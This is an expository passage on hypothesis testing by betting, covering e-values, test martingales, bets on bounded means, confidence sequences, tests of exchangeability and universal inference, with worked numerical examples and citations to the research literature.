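Suppose that a false rejection at level α does harm 1/α, because people act more boldly on a stricter test. With α fixed in advance, the expected harm under the null is at most α × 1/α = 1. Now let her claim the 1% level whenever p is at most 0.01 and the 5% level when p is between 0.01 and 0.05. The expected harm is

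0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8.

If she also claims the 0.1% level when she can, her expected payoff rises to 2.7. If she can choose any level, it is infinite, for the same reason that 1/p isn't a fair bet.

With an e-value, she can reject at level α only if E is at least 1/α. The harm is then never more than E, whichever level she picks and whenever she picks it, so its expected value is at most 1. Chugg and colleagues call this post-hoc validity and report that the only p-values with this property are the reciprocals of e-values. The property matters less if harm doesn't grow like 1/α. For example, a regulator who approves or refuses a drug causes the same harm whatever the level.

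### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues collect 21 criteria for a good measure of evidence, mostly from three schools of statistics that disagree about what such a measure should do, and add some of their own. One school wants bounds on error rates, another wants evidence to be a likelihood ratio, and Bayesians want a measure of how far the data should change one's beliefs. The total of 21 counts a strict and a loose version of the same principle separately. The table shows ten of the criteria. "No" includes cases where a criterion doesn't apply to the measure.

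| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor with subjective prior | Every e-value | Some e-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no rival hypothesis | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bounds error rates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles composite nulls | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
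| Allows unplanned further studies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coherence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Allows early stopping within a study | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores what might have happened within a study | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Twelve of the 21 criteria hold for every e-value and three more hold in part. The other six can fail, and some of these failures are much more serious than others.

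Consistency requires the evidence to grow without limit when the alternative is true and to shrink to zero when the null is true. A Skeptic who never bets fails this requirement because their wealth stays at 1 in both cases, but this only shows that the rules don't force Skeptic to bet. An e-value designed for a batch of 100 patients is undefined after 60, but anyone who may want to stop early can easily avoid this problem by using an e-process.

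Coherence is harder to achieve. If we have strong evidence that a coin's probability of heads is neither 0.4 nor 0.5, we should have at least as much evidence that it isn't 0.5. Skeptic's wealth can violate this if he makes no bet against 0.5 alone and, in a separate game, buys a payoff of 1.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails against the pair. After a head, he has 1.4 against the pair but only 1 against 0.5 alone. Some methods of constructing e-values are always coherent, including universal inference, which divides by the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the data. But when the alternative is a single distribution, universal inference is inadmissible, and the growth-optimal e-value that dominates it is incoherent.

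Dynamic consistency requires the same answer whether we analyse the data together or in pieces. Suppose 100 tosses give 70 heads, and Skeptic spreads his money evenly over all possible probabilities of heads. Over the whole sequence he multiplies his money by 427. If he treats the tosses as two studies of 50, with 35 heads in each, and spreads his money evenly again at the start of the second, he multiplies it by 9.8 in each study and by about 96 in all. Both figures are valid, but in the second case he ignores what he learned from the first 50 tosses.

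The two remaining failures concern the likelihood principle, according to which evidence depends on the data only through the probabilities that the hypotheses give them. A story by the statistician John Pratt shows why people care about this principle. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value. He then learns that her voltmeter reads only up to 10. None of the readings was that high, but he has to redo the calculation because one could have been. She tells him that she had a better meter ready for high readings, so he returns to his first p-value. The next day she discovers that the better meter was broken, and he has to change the p-value again. The engineer doesn't see why a meter she never used should affect her results.

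The broken meter does not affect the likelihood ratio of two distributions. According to Chugg and colleagues, it is an open question whether e-processes for larger hypotheses can be made equally robust, because the usual definition of an e-process depends on how the data arrive.

Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard. The right-hand column makes e-values look especially good because each row can use a different e-value. Ramdas and Grünwald have also done much to develop e-values, and some criteria, such as the one on unplanned further studies, come largely from their field. Still, the table reasonably supports the claim that e-values combine error bounds with the freedom to continue, which neither p-values nor subjective Bayes factors do.

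### Objections and replies

Two honest analysts can get very different results from the same data. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Skeptic who bet on 0.7 has 0.78 and the one who bet on 0.6 has 7.5. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values depend on the choice of test statistic and Bayes factors on the choice of prior. But they concede that users of p-values agree more on what makes a good test (power) than users of e-values do on what makes a good bet. Shafer considers it an advantage that a score openly depends on the bet, but this doesn't help a reader decide between 0.78 and 7.5.

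Low wealth may mean only that Skeptic bet badly. Shafer accepts this, and says that Skeptic may need to try a different bet next time. To treat a failed bet as support for the null, Skeptic would have to argue that he is so skilful, and his data so extensive, that nobody else could have won either. But when the bet is a likelihood ratio and the implied alternative is a serious hypothesis, a wealth of 1/20 means that the data favour the null over that alternative by 20 to 1. This comparison does not cover other alternatives. Vovk gives more weight to repeated failure, and regards a published theory's probabilities as close to objective once many serious attempts to bet against them have failed.

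The statistician Ryan Martin objects that betting scores waste evidence, because they must always be smaller than 1/p. He is right about calibrated p-values. A calibrator f is decreasing and the total area under it is 1, so p × f(p) is at most the area from 0 to p, which cannot exceed 1. The loss can be large even for a well-designed bet. If a normal observation is z standard errors above the null, the best alternative in hindsight gives a likelihood ratio of exp(z²/2). This reaches 20 only when z is about 2.45, a one-sided p-value of 0.007, whereas an ordinary one-sided 5% test rejects at 1.645. If Skeptic had bet in advance on the alternative that is best for z = 2.45, his chance of reaching 20 under the null would have been 0.7% rather than the 5% that Markov's inequality allows.

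Part of the answer is that a wealth of 20 is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05, which Jeffreys's rule equates to a wealth of about 3. The rest is a disadvantage of being able to continue testing, and Shafer himself recommends the Neyman–Pearson approach for hypotheses that nobody will test again.

Betting doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting. If 20 laboratories each make an all-or-nothing bet at the 5% level against a true hypothesis, the chance that at least one of them multiplies its money by 20 is 64%. If only the winners publish, readers won't see the losing bets. Pooling all the stakes would correct the result, but readers can't do this without knowing about every bet. Vovk therefore counts a test as valid only if people record the observations fully, according to a protocol fixed in advance. In the discussion of Shafer's paper, Stephen Senn makes a similar point about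 gambling, where you can bet on anything you like provided you put up the money and register the bet. He also warns that replacing p-values won't by itself end their abuse.

Biased data are just as damaging. Shafer cites research on medical databases in which tests at a supposed 5% level rejected about half of the hypotheses known to be true. A bettor would also have won by betting against the rejected hypotheses. His winnings would have counted against the hypothesis and the assumptions about the data taken together, so a reader who blamed the hypothesis alone would have been misled.

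Other critics doubt that betting is the right language. Harry Crane thinks play money defeats the purpose, because scientists should face real losses when they are wrong. Christian Hennig worries instead that scientists who think like gamblers will want to win, when journals already reward them too much for finding effects. Shafer answers that we want scientists to try hard to win, and he relies on the implied target to stop journals from rewarding only the winners.

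His main claim is that people will understand bets more easily. He asks us to imagine telling a teenager that someone turned $1 into $10 by betting against her weather app, and then that the app's errors were larger than a statistical model would lead us to expect 99% of the time. He is surely right that she would remember the first version better, but we would need experiments to know whether she would also draw the correct conclusion from it. Participants in the discussion asked for such experiments, and Judith ter Schure, an applied statistician who already prefers bets, offered to try to design one.

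## Betting against partial forecasts: how a test martingale replaces a distributional assumption

Suppose Forecaster predicts that stroke patients will regain, on average, half of the movement they have lost, but gives no distribution. Every patient might regain exactly half, or half of them might recover completely and the rest not at all. Skeptic can still bet against him by buying or selling the outcome at the predicted mean. If the outcomes have known limits, these bets give a valid test of the mean without assuming that the outcomes are independent or follow any particular distribution.

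### Bets on a mean

Let each outcome y be a number between 0 and 1, and let Forecaster announce only its mean, m. A contract that pays y then costs m. If Skeptic has wealth 1 and buys λ contracts, he finishes the round with

1 + λ(y − m).

A negative λ means Skeptic sells. The worst outcome is 0 for a buyer and 1 for a seller, so the no-bankruptcy rule requires λ to lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m, the same limits as in the binary game.

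In later rounds he buys λ contracts for each unit of wealth, so his wealth is the product of these factors. Here is a short run with m = 0.5 and λ = 1 throughout.

| Round | Outcome y | Factor 1 + (y − 0.5) | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.40 |

Suppose that Forecaster is right, in the sense that every outcome has expected value m given the past. Skeptic chooses λₙ before he sees yₙ, so

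E[Kₙ | past] = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(E[yₙ | past] − m)) = Kₙ₋₁.

Skeptic's wealth is never negative and starts at 1, so it is a test martingale, and his chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The calculation uses only the conditional mean of yₙ. One outcome may come from a coin toss and the next from a smooth distribution, and the spread may depend on everything that has happened so far. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) let an adversary choose each distribution after seeing Skeptic's bet, provided that its mean is m. They also prove that if Skeptic's wealth is a martingale for even one fixed λ other than zero, every outcome must have conditional mean m, so the martingale property is equivalent to the hypothesis.

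The tester may also use earlier results to choose where the next observation comes from, for example which dose to give the next patient. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, prove that the bets then stay valid as long as the null is true for every dose.

Drawing from a finite list without replacement is a simple case of dependence. Suppose Forecaster claims that ten numbers in a hat average 0.5, and so add up to 5. If the first three draws are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the other seven numbers must add up to 2.6, and the price of the next draw falls to 2.6/7, or about 0.37. Each bet is fair given the earlier draws. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use such bets to estimate the mean of a finite list.

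Independence is unnecessary, but the conditional mean has to be m in every round, which is a stronger requirement than a long-run average of m. If m is 0.5 and the outcomes alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, a Skeptic who notices the pattern can sell before each 0.4 and buy before each 0.6. With the largest stakes allowed, his capital grows 20% per round and passes 20 in 17 rounds, although the long-run average is exactly 0.5.

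### Can Skeptic find a better bet?

A bet on the mean pays a straight-line function of y. Clerico (2024), in *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation*, proves that Skeptic gains nothing by using a curved payoff E(y) instead. If E(y) has expected value at most 1 under every distribution with mean m, some straight-line bet pays at least as much for every y.

The argument needs only distributions with two possible outcomes. Pick an outcome u below m and an outcome v above it, and weight them so that their mean is m. The expected payoff is then the height, at m, of the straight line that joins E(u) to E(v). This height is at most 1, and rearranging the inequality gives

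(E(v) − 1)/(v − m) ≤ (1 − E(u))/(m − u).

Because this holds for every u and v, some λ is at least as large as every left-hand side and no larger than any right-hand side. The line 1 + λ(y − m) then lies on or above E(y) on both sides of m. At m, E is at most 1, because an outcome that always equals m has mean m. The line is never negative, because E isn't, so Skeptic may buy it.

Clerico extends the result to e-processes. When the null hypothesis fixes only the conditional mean, then for any e-process, some sequence of linear bets does at least as well after every round.

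A tester who assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution can make more bets. Suppose there are two rounds, each with possible outcomes 0, ½ and 1 and mean ½, and a ticket pays only if the first outcome is 1 and the second is ½. If ½ has probability q, then 1 has probability (1 − q)/2, so the ticket wins with probability q(1 − q)/2. This is at most 1/8, so a ticket bought for 1 can pay 8. Clerico's example pays 4 and supposedly can't be improved, but the formula in the same paper allows 8. Without the extra assumption, the first outcome could be 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second always ½. The ticket would then win half the time, so it could pay only 2. Clerico leaves open what the full set of bets looks like for longer sequences and more possible outcomes.

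Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*, give a much more general version. Suppose the null contains every distribution under which each of the quantities g₁(y), …, g_d(y) has expected value at most 0. In the game, these are contracts that Forecaster gives away for nothing. The theorem is that every e-variable is at most

1 + π₁g₁(y) + … + π_d g_d(y)

for some nonnegative numbers π₁, …, π_d, except perhaps on outcomes that the null rules out. Skeptic therefore loses nothing by sticking to the contracts on offer.

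### From bets to an interval

When nobody has announced a mean, Skeptic can play a separate game against every candidate m, starting each with one unit. He rules out a candidate when his wealth against it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that he ever rules out the true mean is at most 5%. He doesn't need to correct for playing infinitely many games, because he makes an error only if he rules out the true mean. The candidates that remain after each round form a 95% confidence sequence, which contains the true mean at all times with probability at least 95%.

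If Skeptic buys as many contracts as he can in every game, so that λ = 1/m, each outcome y multiplies his wealth by y/m. After the earlier outcomes 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, he has 0.3024/m⁴. This is at least 20 for every m up to about 0.35, so 0.35 is a 95% lower limit for the mean. The strategy is reckless, since a single outcome of 0 would have bankrupted him in every game.

For a two-sided interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split Skeptic's money in each game between an account that only buys and one that only sells. In round t the recommended size of the bet is

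√(2 log(2/α) / (σ̂² t log(t + 1))),

where σ̂² is the variance estimated from earlier outcomes. They cap the bet at a half or three quarters of the largest stake allowed. Skeptic bets more when the outcomes vary little, because he is then less likely to suffer a large loss. There is no simple formula for the ends of the interval, so a computer finds them by checking a grid of possible means. Some strategies can leave gaps in the set of remaining candidates, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that theirs gives an interval if Skeptic rules out m only when one of the two accounts alone reaches 1/α.

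### Comparison with older intervals

The best-known interval for the mean of n outcomes between 0 and 1 comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It extends √(log(2/α)/(2n)) on either side of the sample mean. An alternative, named after Sergei Bernstein, uses the variance as well. Both are themselves betting intervals, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out. The bet behind Hoeffding's interval is

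exp(λ(y − m) − λ²/8),

which has an expected value of at most 1 whenever y is between 0 and 1 and has mean m.

Clerico proves that for each Hoeffding bet, except the trivial one with λ = 0, some straight-line bet does better. For m = 0.5 and λ = 1, the Hoeffding bet pays 0.535 on 0, 0.882 on 0.5 and 1.455 on 1. The straight-line bet with λ = 0.92 pays 0.540, 1 and 1.460. The payoffs on 0 and 1 are almost the same, so Hoeffding's bet is nearly as good for coin tosses, but it loses 12% whenever an outcome equals the predicted mean. On the four outcomes above, the Hoeffding bet turns 1 into 1.65, while the straight-line bet turns 1 into 2.26. Hoeffding's one-sided lower limit from the same data is 0.14 rather than 0.35, and it is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

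An empirical Bernstein interval estimates the variance from the data, so it is narrower when the outcomes vary little. For independent draws with standard deviation σ, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version for a fixed sample size has a 95% half-width of about 2.72σ/√n when n is large. An earlier version by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil gives 2.96σ/√n. The usual normal approximation gives 1.96σ/√n but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at any particular sample size. Hoeffding's half-width is 2.72σ/√n with σ set to ½, the largest standard deviation that outcomes between 0 and 1 can have.

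In simulations, straight-line bets gave narrower intervals than either of the older approaches when the data were skewed and had low variance. One example used a distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.068. By the formulas above, even the Bernstein interval is about seven times narrower than Hoeffding's for this distribution in large samples. The straight-line bets gain further because their intervals don't have to be symmetric. All the methods performed about equally well for fair coin tosses, as expected, because coin tosses have the largest possible variance and Hoeffding's bets waste the least on them.

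### Outcomes without limits

If an outcome can be any real number and Forecaster prices only the mean, Skeptic has no useful bet. Some outcome would bankrupt him however small his stake. Nonlinear payoffs don't help, because for any outcome x, some distribution with the announced mean gives x a probability as close to 1 as we like and puts the rest on a single, very distant value. A payoff above 1 on x would therefore have an expected value above 1 under some of these distributions. Larsson and colleagues conclude that the only admissible bet pays 1 whatever happens.

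Skeptic needs only one limit on y to bet in one direction. If y can't be negative but has no upper limit, he can buy it, since he can lose at most what he paid, but he can't safely sell it. He can therefore find a lower limit for mean income from a sample of incomes, but not an upper one, because the sample may have missed a few billionaires.

A limit on the variance makes bets in both directions possible. If Forecaster announces a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most σ, Larsson and colleagues show that the admissible bets are

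1 + αy + β(y²/σ² − 1), with σ²α² + (2β − 1)² ≤ 1.

For example, α = 1/σ and β = ½ give a payoff of ½(1 + y/σ)², which is 4.5 for an outcome two standard deviations above the mean and zero for an outcome one standard deviation below. Skeptic could lose any amount by buying y alone, so he also buys y² to keep the payoff from going negative.

### Normal outcomes with announced variances

Forecaster can go further and claim that each outcome is normal with mean m and a variance vₙ, which he announces at the start of the round. Under this claim, exp(λ(y − m)) costs exp(λ²vₙ/2). Dividing the payoff by its price and multiplying over the rounds gives Skeptic a wealth of

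exp(λS − λ²V/2),

where S is the sum of the differences y − m and V is the sum of the announced variances. Ramdas and colleagues use this as a simple example of one martingale that is valid under very many distributions. In any one round Forecaster has announced a complete distribution, but he hasn't explained how the variances will change. They may respond to earlier outcomes in any way, as the volatility of a share price does, and Skeptic needs no model of it.

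Skeptic doesn't need exact normality either. For a positive λ, he only needs exp(λ(y − m)) to have an expected value of at most exp(λ²vₙ/2). Outcomes that satisfy this for every positive λ are called sub-Gaussian. Larsson and colleagues prove that, for this null, Skeptic can't do better than to spread his money over exponential bets with different values of λ.

The bet that pays exp(y − ½) per unit staked is fair if y is standard normal, but a correct mean and variance alone do not make it fair. Suppose that y is 10 with probability 1/101 and −0.1 otherwise, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. The expected payoff is then about 133, because an outcome of 10 pays more than 13,000. If Skeptic starts with 1 and stakes everything on this bet each round, his capital reaches at least 20 if a 10 turns up in the first 11 rounds. The chance of this is about 10%, twice the 5% limit that Ville's inequality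 would give if the outcomes were standard normal. The safer bet, which pays ½(1 + y)², has an expected payoff of exactly 1, because its expectation depends only on the mean and variance.

### Symmetry

Forecaster may refuse to announce any variance and claim only that each outcome is symmetric around m, given the past. Write z for y − m. Once we know the size of z, its sign is a fair coin toss, so Skeptic can bet on the sign at even odds and let his stake depend on the size. Ramdas and colleagues show that his wealth is a test martingale exactly when his payoff in each round satisfies

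f(z) + f(−z) = 2.

The best-known process for this null, due to Victor de la Peña, is exp(S − V/2), where S is the sum of the z's and V is now the sum of their squares. It has the same form as the normal case with λ = 1, but V is computed from the data, so we don't need to know the variance. The process works even for the Cauchy distribution, which has neither a variance nor a mean.

Each bet is valid because its payoffs on z and −z have an average of at most 1. That average is exp(−z²/2) × cosh z, where cosh z is the average of eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ. It can't exceed 1 because cosh z is at most exp(z²/2).

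The average of the payoffs for z and −z is strictly below 1 unless z = 0, so Skeptic overpays in almost every round and his wealth is only a test supermartingale. This makes the process inadmissible. Ramdas and colleagues repair it by keeping the payoff for each positive z and raising the payoff for −z until the two add up to 2. The repaired bet is admissible, but for z above 2 it oddly pays more on the negative outcome than on the positive one. Since the original bet is meant for someone who expects positive outcomes, a better replacement is eᶻ/cosh z, which equals 1 + tanh z. It also pays at least as much as the original on every outcome, and it always pays more on the positive outcome than on the negative one.

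| z | Original bet, exp(z − z²/2) | Repaired bet | 1 + tanh z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0006 | 1.78 | 0.005 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.995 |

Good evidence against symmetry around 0 doesn't show that the mean isn't 0. The two-valued outcome from the normal case has mean 0 but is far from symmetric around it. If Skeptic bets on negative outcomes with 1 − tanh z, he gains about 10% whenever y is −0.1, and his capital reaches 20 if the first 32 rounds bring no 10, which happens about 73% of the time.

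### A range of prices

Forecaster may say only that the mean of y is between a and b. He then sells y at the higher price, b, and buys it at the lower price, a. By the theorem of Larsson and colleagues, Skeptic needs only these two contracts. He should use only one of them in each round, since buying at b and selling at a loses b − a for certain. He can buy up to 1/b contracts or sell up to 1/(1 − a).

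Suppose a weather service puts the chance of rain each day between 30% and 50%. For each unit of his wealth, Skeptic can spend 0.2 on 0.4 tickets at a price of 0.5, which leaves him with 1.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. His expected payoff is 1 if the true chance is 50% and 0.92 if it is 30%, so his wealth is a test supermartingale, even if the true chance changes from day to day within the range. If it rains on 60 days out of 100, he finishes with the same 7.5 as the earlier Skeptic who bet on 60% heads against a fair coin.

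Forecaster can protect himself by announcing a wide range. If he always announces a range from 0 to 1, Skeptic pays 1 to buy a ticket and receives nothing for selling one, so Skeptic can never make money. Skeptic's wealth can therefore show that a forecast is false, but it can't show that a forecast is too wide to be useful.

### What Skeptic still has to assume

The other assumptions vary from case to case, but Skeptic must always bet before he sees the outcome, and Forecaster's claim must always hold given the past, not just on average.

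| Forecaster's claim | What Skeptic needs | How a false alarm can arise |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is m | Limits on the outcome, known in advance | The outcomes go beyond the limits, or their mean is predictable from the past |
| The mean is between a and b | The same | The same, if the predictable mean leaves the range |
| The mean is m and the variance is at most σ² | No limits or particular shape | The mean is right but the variance is too large |
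| The outcomes are normal, with announced variances | Normal or sub-Gaussian tails | The mean and variance are right, but extreme outcomes are too common |
| The outcomes are symmetric around m | No limits, mean or variance | The mean is m, but the distribution is skewed |

Skeptic can't learn the limits in the first two rows from the data, because the largest value so far may not be the largest possible. Smaller stakes give him some protection. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, he stays solvent as long as no outcome falls below −0.5, but with λ = 2, an outcome of −0.2 leaves him 0.4 in debt. He can also replace every outcome beyond a limit with the limit itself, but he then tests the mean of the altered outcomes.

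A confidence sequence also requires the conditional mean to be constant. If the mean is 0.2 for a long time and then 0.8, Skeptic may first rule out every candidate well above 0.2 and later rule out the rest, leaving an empty interval. When the mean is constant, this happens with probability at most 5%, so an empty interval is evidence that the mean has changed.

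## Hypotheses that contain many distributions

Suppose Forecaster says that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4 but won't say which, and Skeptic suspects that the coin is fair. Even if he is right, Skeptic can't expect to profit from a single toss. If he stakes 1 for a payoff of a on heads and b on tails, the payoff's expected value must be at most 1 under both of Forecaster's coins. Adding the two conditions gives a + b ≤ 2, so the expected value under a fair coin is also at most 1.

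Skeptic can do better by betting on two tosses together. Either of Forecaster's coins gives two different results with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8, while a fair coin does so half the time. So Skeptic buys a contract that pays 4/3 if the results differ and 4/5 if they match. Under either of Forecaster's coins it costs

3/8 × 4/3 + 5/8 × 4/5 = 1,

and under a fair coin it is worth about 1.07.

The contract is fair only because Forecaster has committed to one coin. If he could swap coins between tosses, the results could differ with probability 5/8, and the contract would be worth 1.13. The weather service that announced a range of 30% to 50% had this freedom. In the coin example, however, the null is a set of distributions for the whole sequence, and one unknown member of the set generates all the data.

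### One game for each member

A bet against a set of distributions must be fair, or worse than fair for Skeptic, under every member. By the argument for a single distribution, the bet's payoff is therefore at most a likelihood ratio against each member, but the implied alternative can differ between members. Multiplying the contract's payoffs by the probabilities under the quarter-heads coin gives an alternative with a 5% chance of two heads and a 45% chance of two tails. The other coin gives an alternative with these two chances swapped, so neither alternative is the fair coin Skeptic had in mind.

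Suppose he wants to stop after one toss. The contract then has a resale value, but the value depends on the coin.

| | Value if heads has probability ¼ | Value if heads has probability ¾ | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First toss heads | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| First toss tails | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Results differ | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Results match | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

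Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, describe testing a null hypothesis that contains many distributions as a set of simultaneous games. Skeptic plays a separate game against each distribution, starting each with one unit of wealth. The data are the same in all the games, but his bets may differ. Forecaster agrees to this on condition that Skeptic reports only his smallest wealth across the games.

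Skeptic's report, his smallest wealth across the games, is an e-process. He doesn't need to know which distribution in the null is true, because his report is never more than his wealth in the game against that distribution, and the expected value of that wealth is at most 1 at any stopping time.

### Why test supermartingales can fail

Ramdas and colleagues use this freedom to test whether a sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable, which means that reordering the outcomes doesn't change their probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable binary sequence behaves as if someone had picked a coin at random and tossed it forever. A bet that is valid for every coin is also valid for a randomly chosen one, so Skeptic only has to consider independent tosses with an unknown probability p of a 1.

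Suppose he looks for a single wealth process that is a test supermartingale for every p. Let his wealth be M after some sequence of tosses, and M₁ or M₀ after the next toss. Then

pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀ ≤ M

for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Letting p approach 1 gives M₁ ≤ M, and letting it approach 0 gives M₀ ≤ M. His wealth can therefore never rise, whatever the data. Even after 99 ones in 100 tosses, his next bet still has to be fair under a coin that gives a 1 only 1% of the time, because such a coin could have produced those tosses.

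Ramdas and colleagues derive the result from a more general theorem. A process that is a test supermartingale under two distributions remains one if the data switch from one distribution to the other partway through, even if the switch depends on earlier outcomes. Changing coins after every toss can produce any distribution over binary sequences, including the one Skeptic suspects. If the null contains every distribution produced by such switching, then, under a technical condition, for every e-process there is a test supermartingale at least as large. Skeptic then loses nothing by keeping a single account, as he did when betting on a mean.

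Separate games make it easy to test exchangeability. Suppose Skeptic suspects that the outcomes will alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and stakes everything on this pattern in every game. As long as the pattern continues, his wealth against each coin is 1 divided by the probability the coin gives to the sequence so far. His smallest wealth across the games is 1, 4, 6.75, 16 and 28.9 after each of the first five tosses, so he can reject exchangeability at the 5% level on the fifth toss.

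If the coin is fair, his smallest wealth after a first toss of 0 is 1, and after the next toss it is either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Its expected next value is 2, which is more than its current value, so it is not a supermartingale. The expected increase is legitimate because he already had 2 in the game against the fair coin. His smallest wealth was only 1 because of the game against a coin that always lands 0, and a second toss of 1 rules that coin out.

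### A test for patterns in the order

Skeptic rarely suspects an exact sequence. A more useful alternative is a Markov chain, in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous outcome. Ramdas and colleagues spread Skeptic's money over all such chains, using weights known as Jeffreys' prior. This is equivalent to a simple rule for predicting each toss. If n earlier tosses followed a 1 and k of them were ones, Skeptic gives the next toss after a 1 a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1) of being a 1. He keeps a separate count for tosses that follow a 0. His smallest wealth is then

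(probability of the data under his predictions) / [(n₁/t)^n₁ × (n₀/t)^n₀],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of ones and zeros in t tosses. The denominator is the highest probability that any coin gives to the data.

Consider 101 tosses with 50 ones, in which 70 of the 100 tosses after the first repeat the one before, and suppose that zeros and ones are equally likely to repeat. The proportion of ones looks fair, but Skeptic's smallest wealth is about 47. If he had known in advance that the chance of a repeat was 70%, his smallest wealth would have been about 3,700. For large t, having to learn the two probabilities reduces his wealth by a factor roughly proportional to t.

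Ramdas and colleagues applied the method to rainfall in North London on 4,404 days from 2007 to 2019. It rained on 59% of the days, and the test decisively rejected exchangeability. The test also detects some departures from exchangeability that it wasn't designed for. In one simulation, the chance of a 1 was 0.1 for the first 5,000 tosses and 0.4 for the next 5,000. All the tosses were independent, but Skeptic's smallest wealth passed 10²⁰, because most of the 1s came in the second half, where the next toss was also more likely to be a 1. The test misses the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, however, because each outcome is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1. Skeptic would have to look back two tosses to see the pattern.

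### Betting on less information

Vladimir Vovk's conformal martingales avoid the impossibility result in another way. Skeptic plays a single game, in which he bets on a summary of the data and ignores the data themselves. After each round he ranks the newest observation by how unusual it is compared with all the observations so far, breaking ties at random, and rescales the rank to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaled rank is called a conformal p-value. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Skeptic can bet on each one with a calibrator and multiply the results to get a true test martingale.

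But the martingale is fair only if Skeptic sees nothing except the p-values. Suppose that a 1 counts as more unusual than a 0, and that Skeptic bets on the second p-value, with a payoff of 2 if it is below a half and 0 otherwise. If he looks at the first toss and makes this bet only when it is a 0, his expected wealth under a fair coin is 1.25 rather than 1. Ramdas and colleagues point out that their own e-process doesn't have this restriction, so Skeptic may use the raw data to decide when to stop. They also note that Vovk's method seems particularly powerful for detecting a sudden change.

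### Universal inference

The exchangeability test is an example of universal inference, a method that Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan published in 2020. In each round, Skeptic uses the earlier outcomes to choose a predictive distribution gₙ for the next one, by any method he likes. After n rounds he reports

Uₙ = g₁(y₁) × … × gₙ(yₙ) / max p(y₁, …, yₙ),

where the maximum is over all distributions in the null. The numerator may use only past data for each prediction, while the denominator fits the null to all the data, including the latest outcome.

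To prove that this is valid, suppose that a particular member P of the null is true. The maximum is at least p(y₁, …, yₙ), so

Uₙ ≤ Kₙ = g₁(y₁) × … × gₙ(yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ).

Kₙ is the wealth of a Skeptic who bets on gₙ in each round at P's prices. It is therefore a test martingale under P, or a test supermartingale if Skeptic sometimes puts money on outcomes that P rules out. The expected value of K_τ is at most 1 for any stopping time τ, so the expected value of U_τ is also at most 1. The same argument applies to every other member of the null. Ville's inequality for Kₙ implies that the probability that Uₙ ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

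The proof does not assume independence or restrict the shape of the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang say that for some simple problems, such as testing whether data come from a mixture of normal distributions, they know of no other valid test. The method fails if Skeptic also fits the numerator to the outcomes it is supposed to predict, because he is then choosing his bets after seeing the outcomes.

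Universal inference can be wasteful, however. For the two coins and a fair alternative, it pays 4/3 if two tosses differ but only 4/9 if they match, whereas Skeptic's original contract pays 4/5 if they match. The expected payoff from universal inference is only 0.78 under either coin.

### The log-optimal bet

The original contract comes from dividing by an average instead of a maximum. The equal mixture of the two coins gives probability 5/16 to each matching pair and 3/16 to each differing pair. A fair coin gives 1/4 to every pair, so dividing its probabilities by the mixture's gives 4/5 for matching pairs and 4/3 for differing pairs.

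Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, show that a best bet of this kind exists for any null and any single alternative Q, with no conditions on either. They call it the numeraire, a term from finance for the asset in which one measures the value of all others. It is an e-variable E*, positive on every outcome that Q allows, such that

Σ q(y) E(y)/E*(y) ≤ 1

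for every other e-variable E. Measured in units of the numeraire, no other bet has a positive expected profit under Q.

This property makes E* the bet with the highest expected logarithm. Because log x is at most x − 1, the expected value of log(E/E*) under Q can't be positive. Conversely, if E* has the highest expected logarithm and Skeptic moves a small fraction of his money from E* to E, the growth rate initially changes in proportion to Σ qE/E* − 1, which therefore can't be positive.

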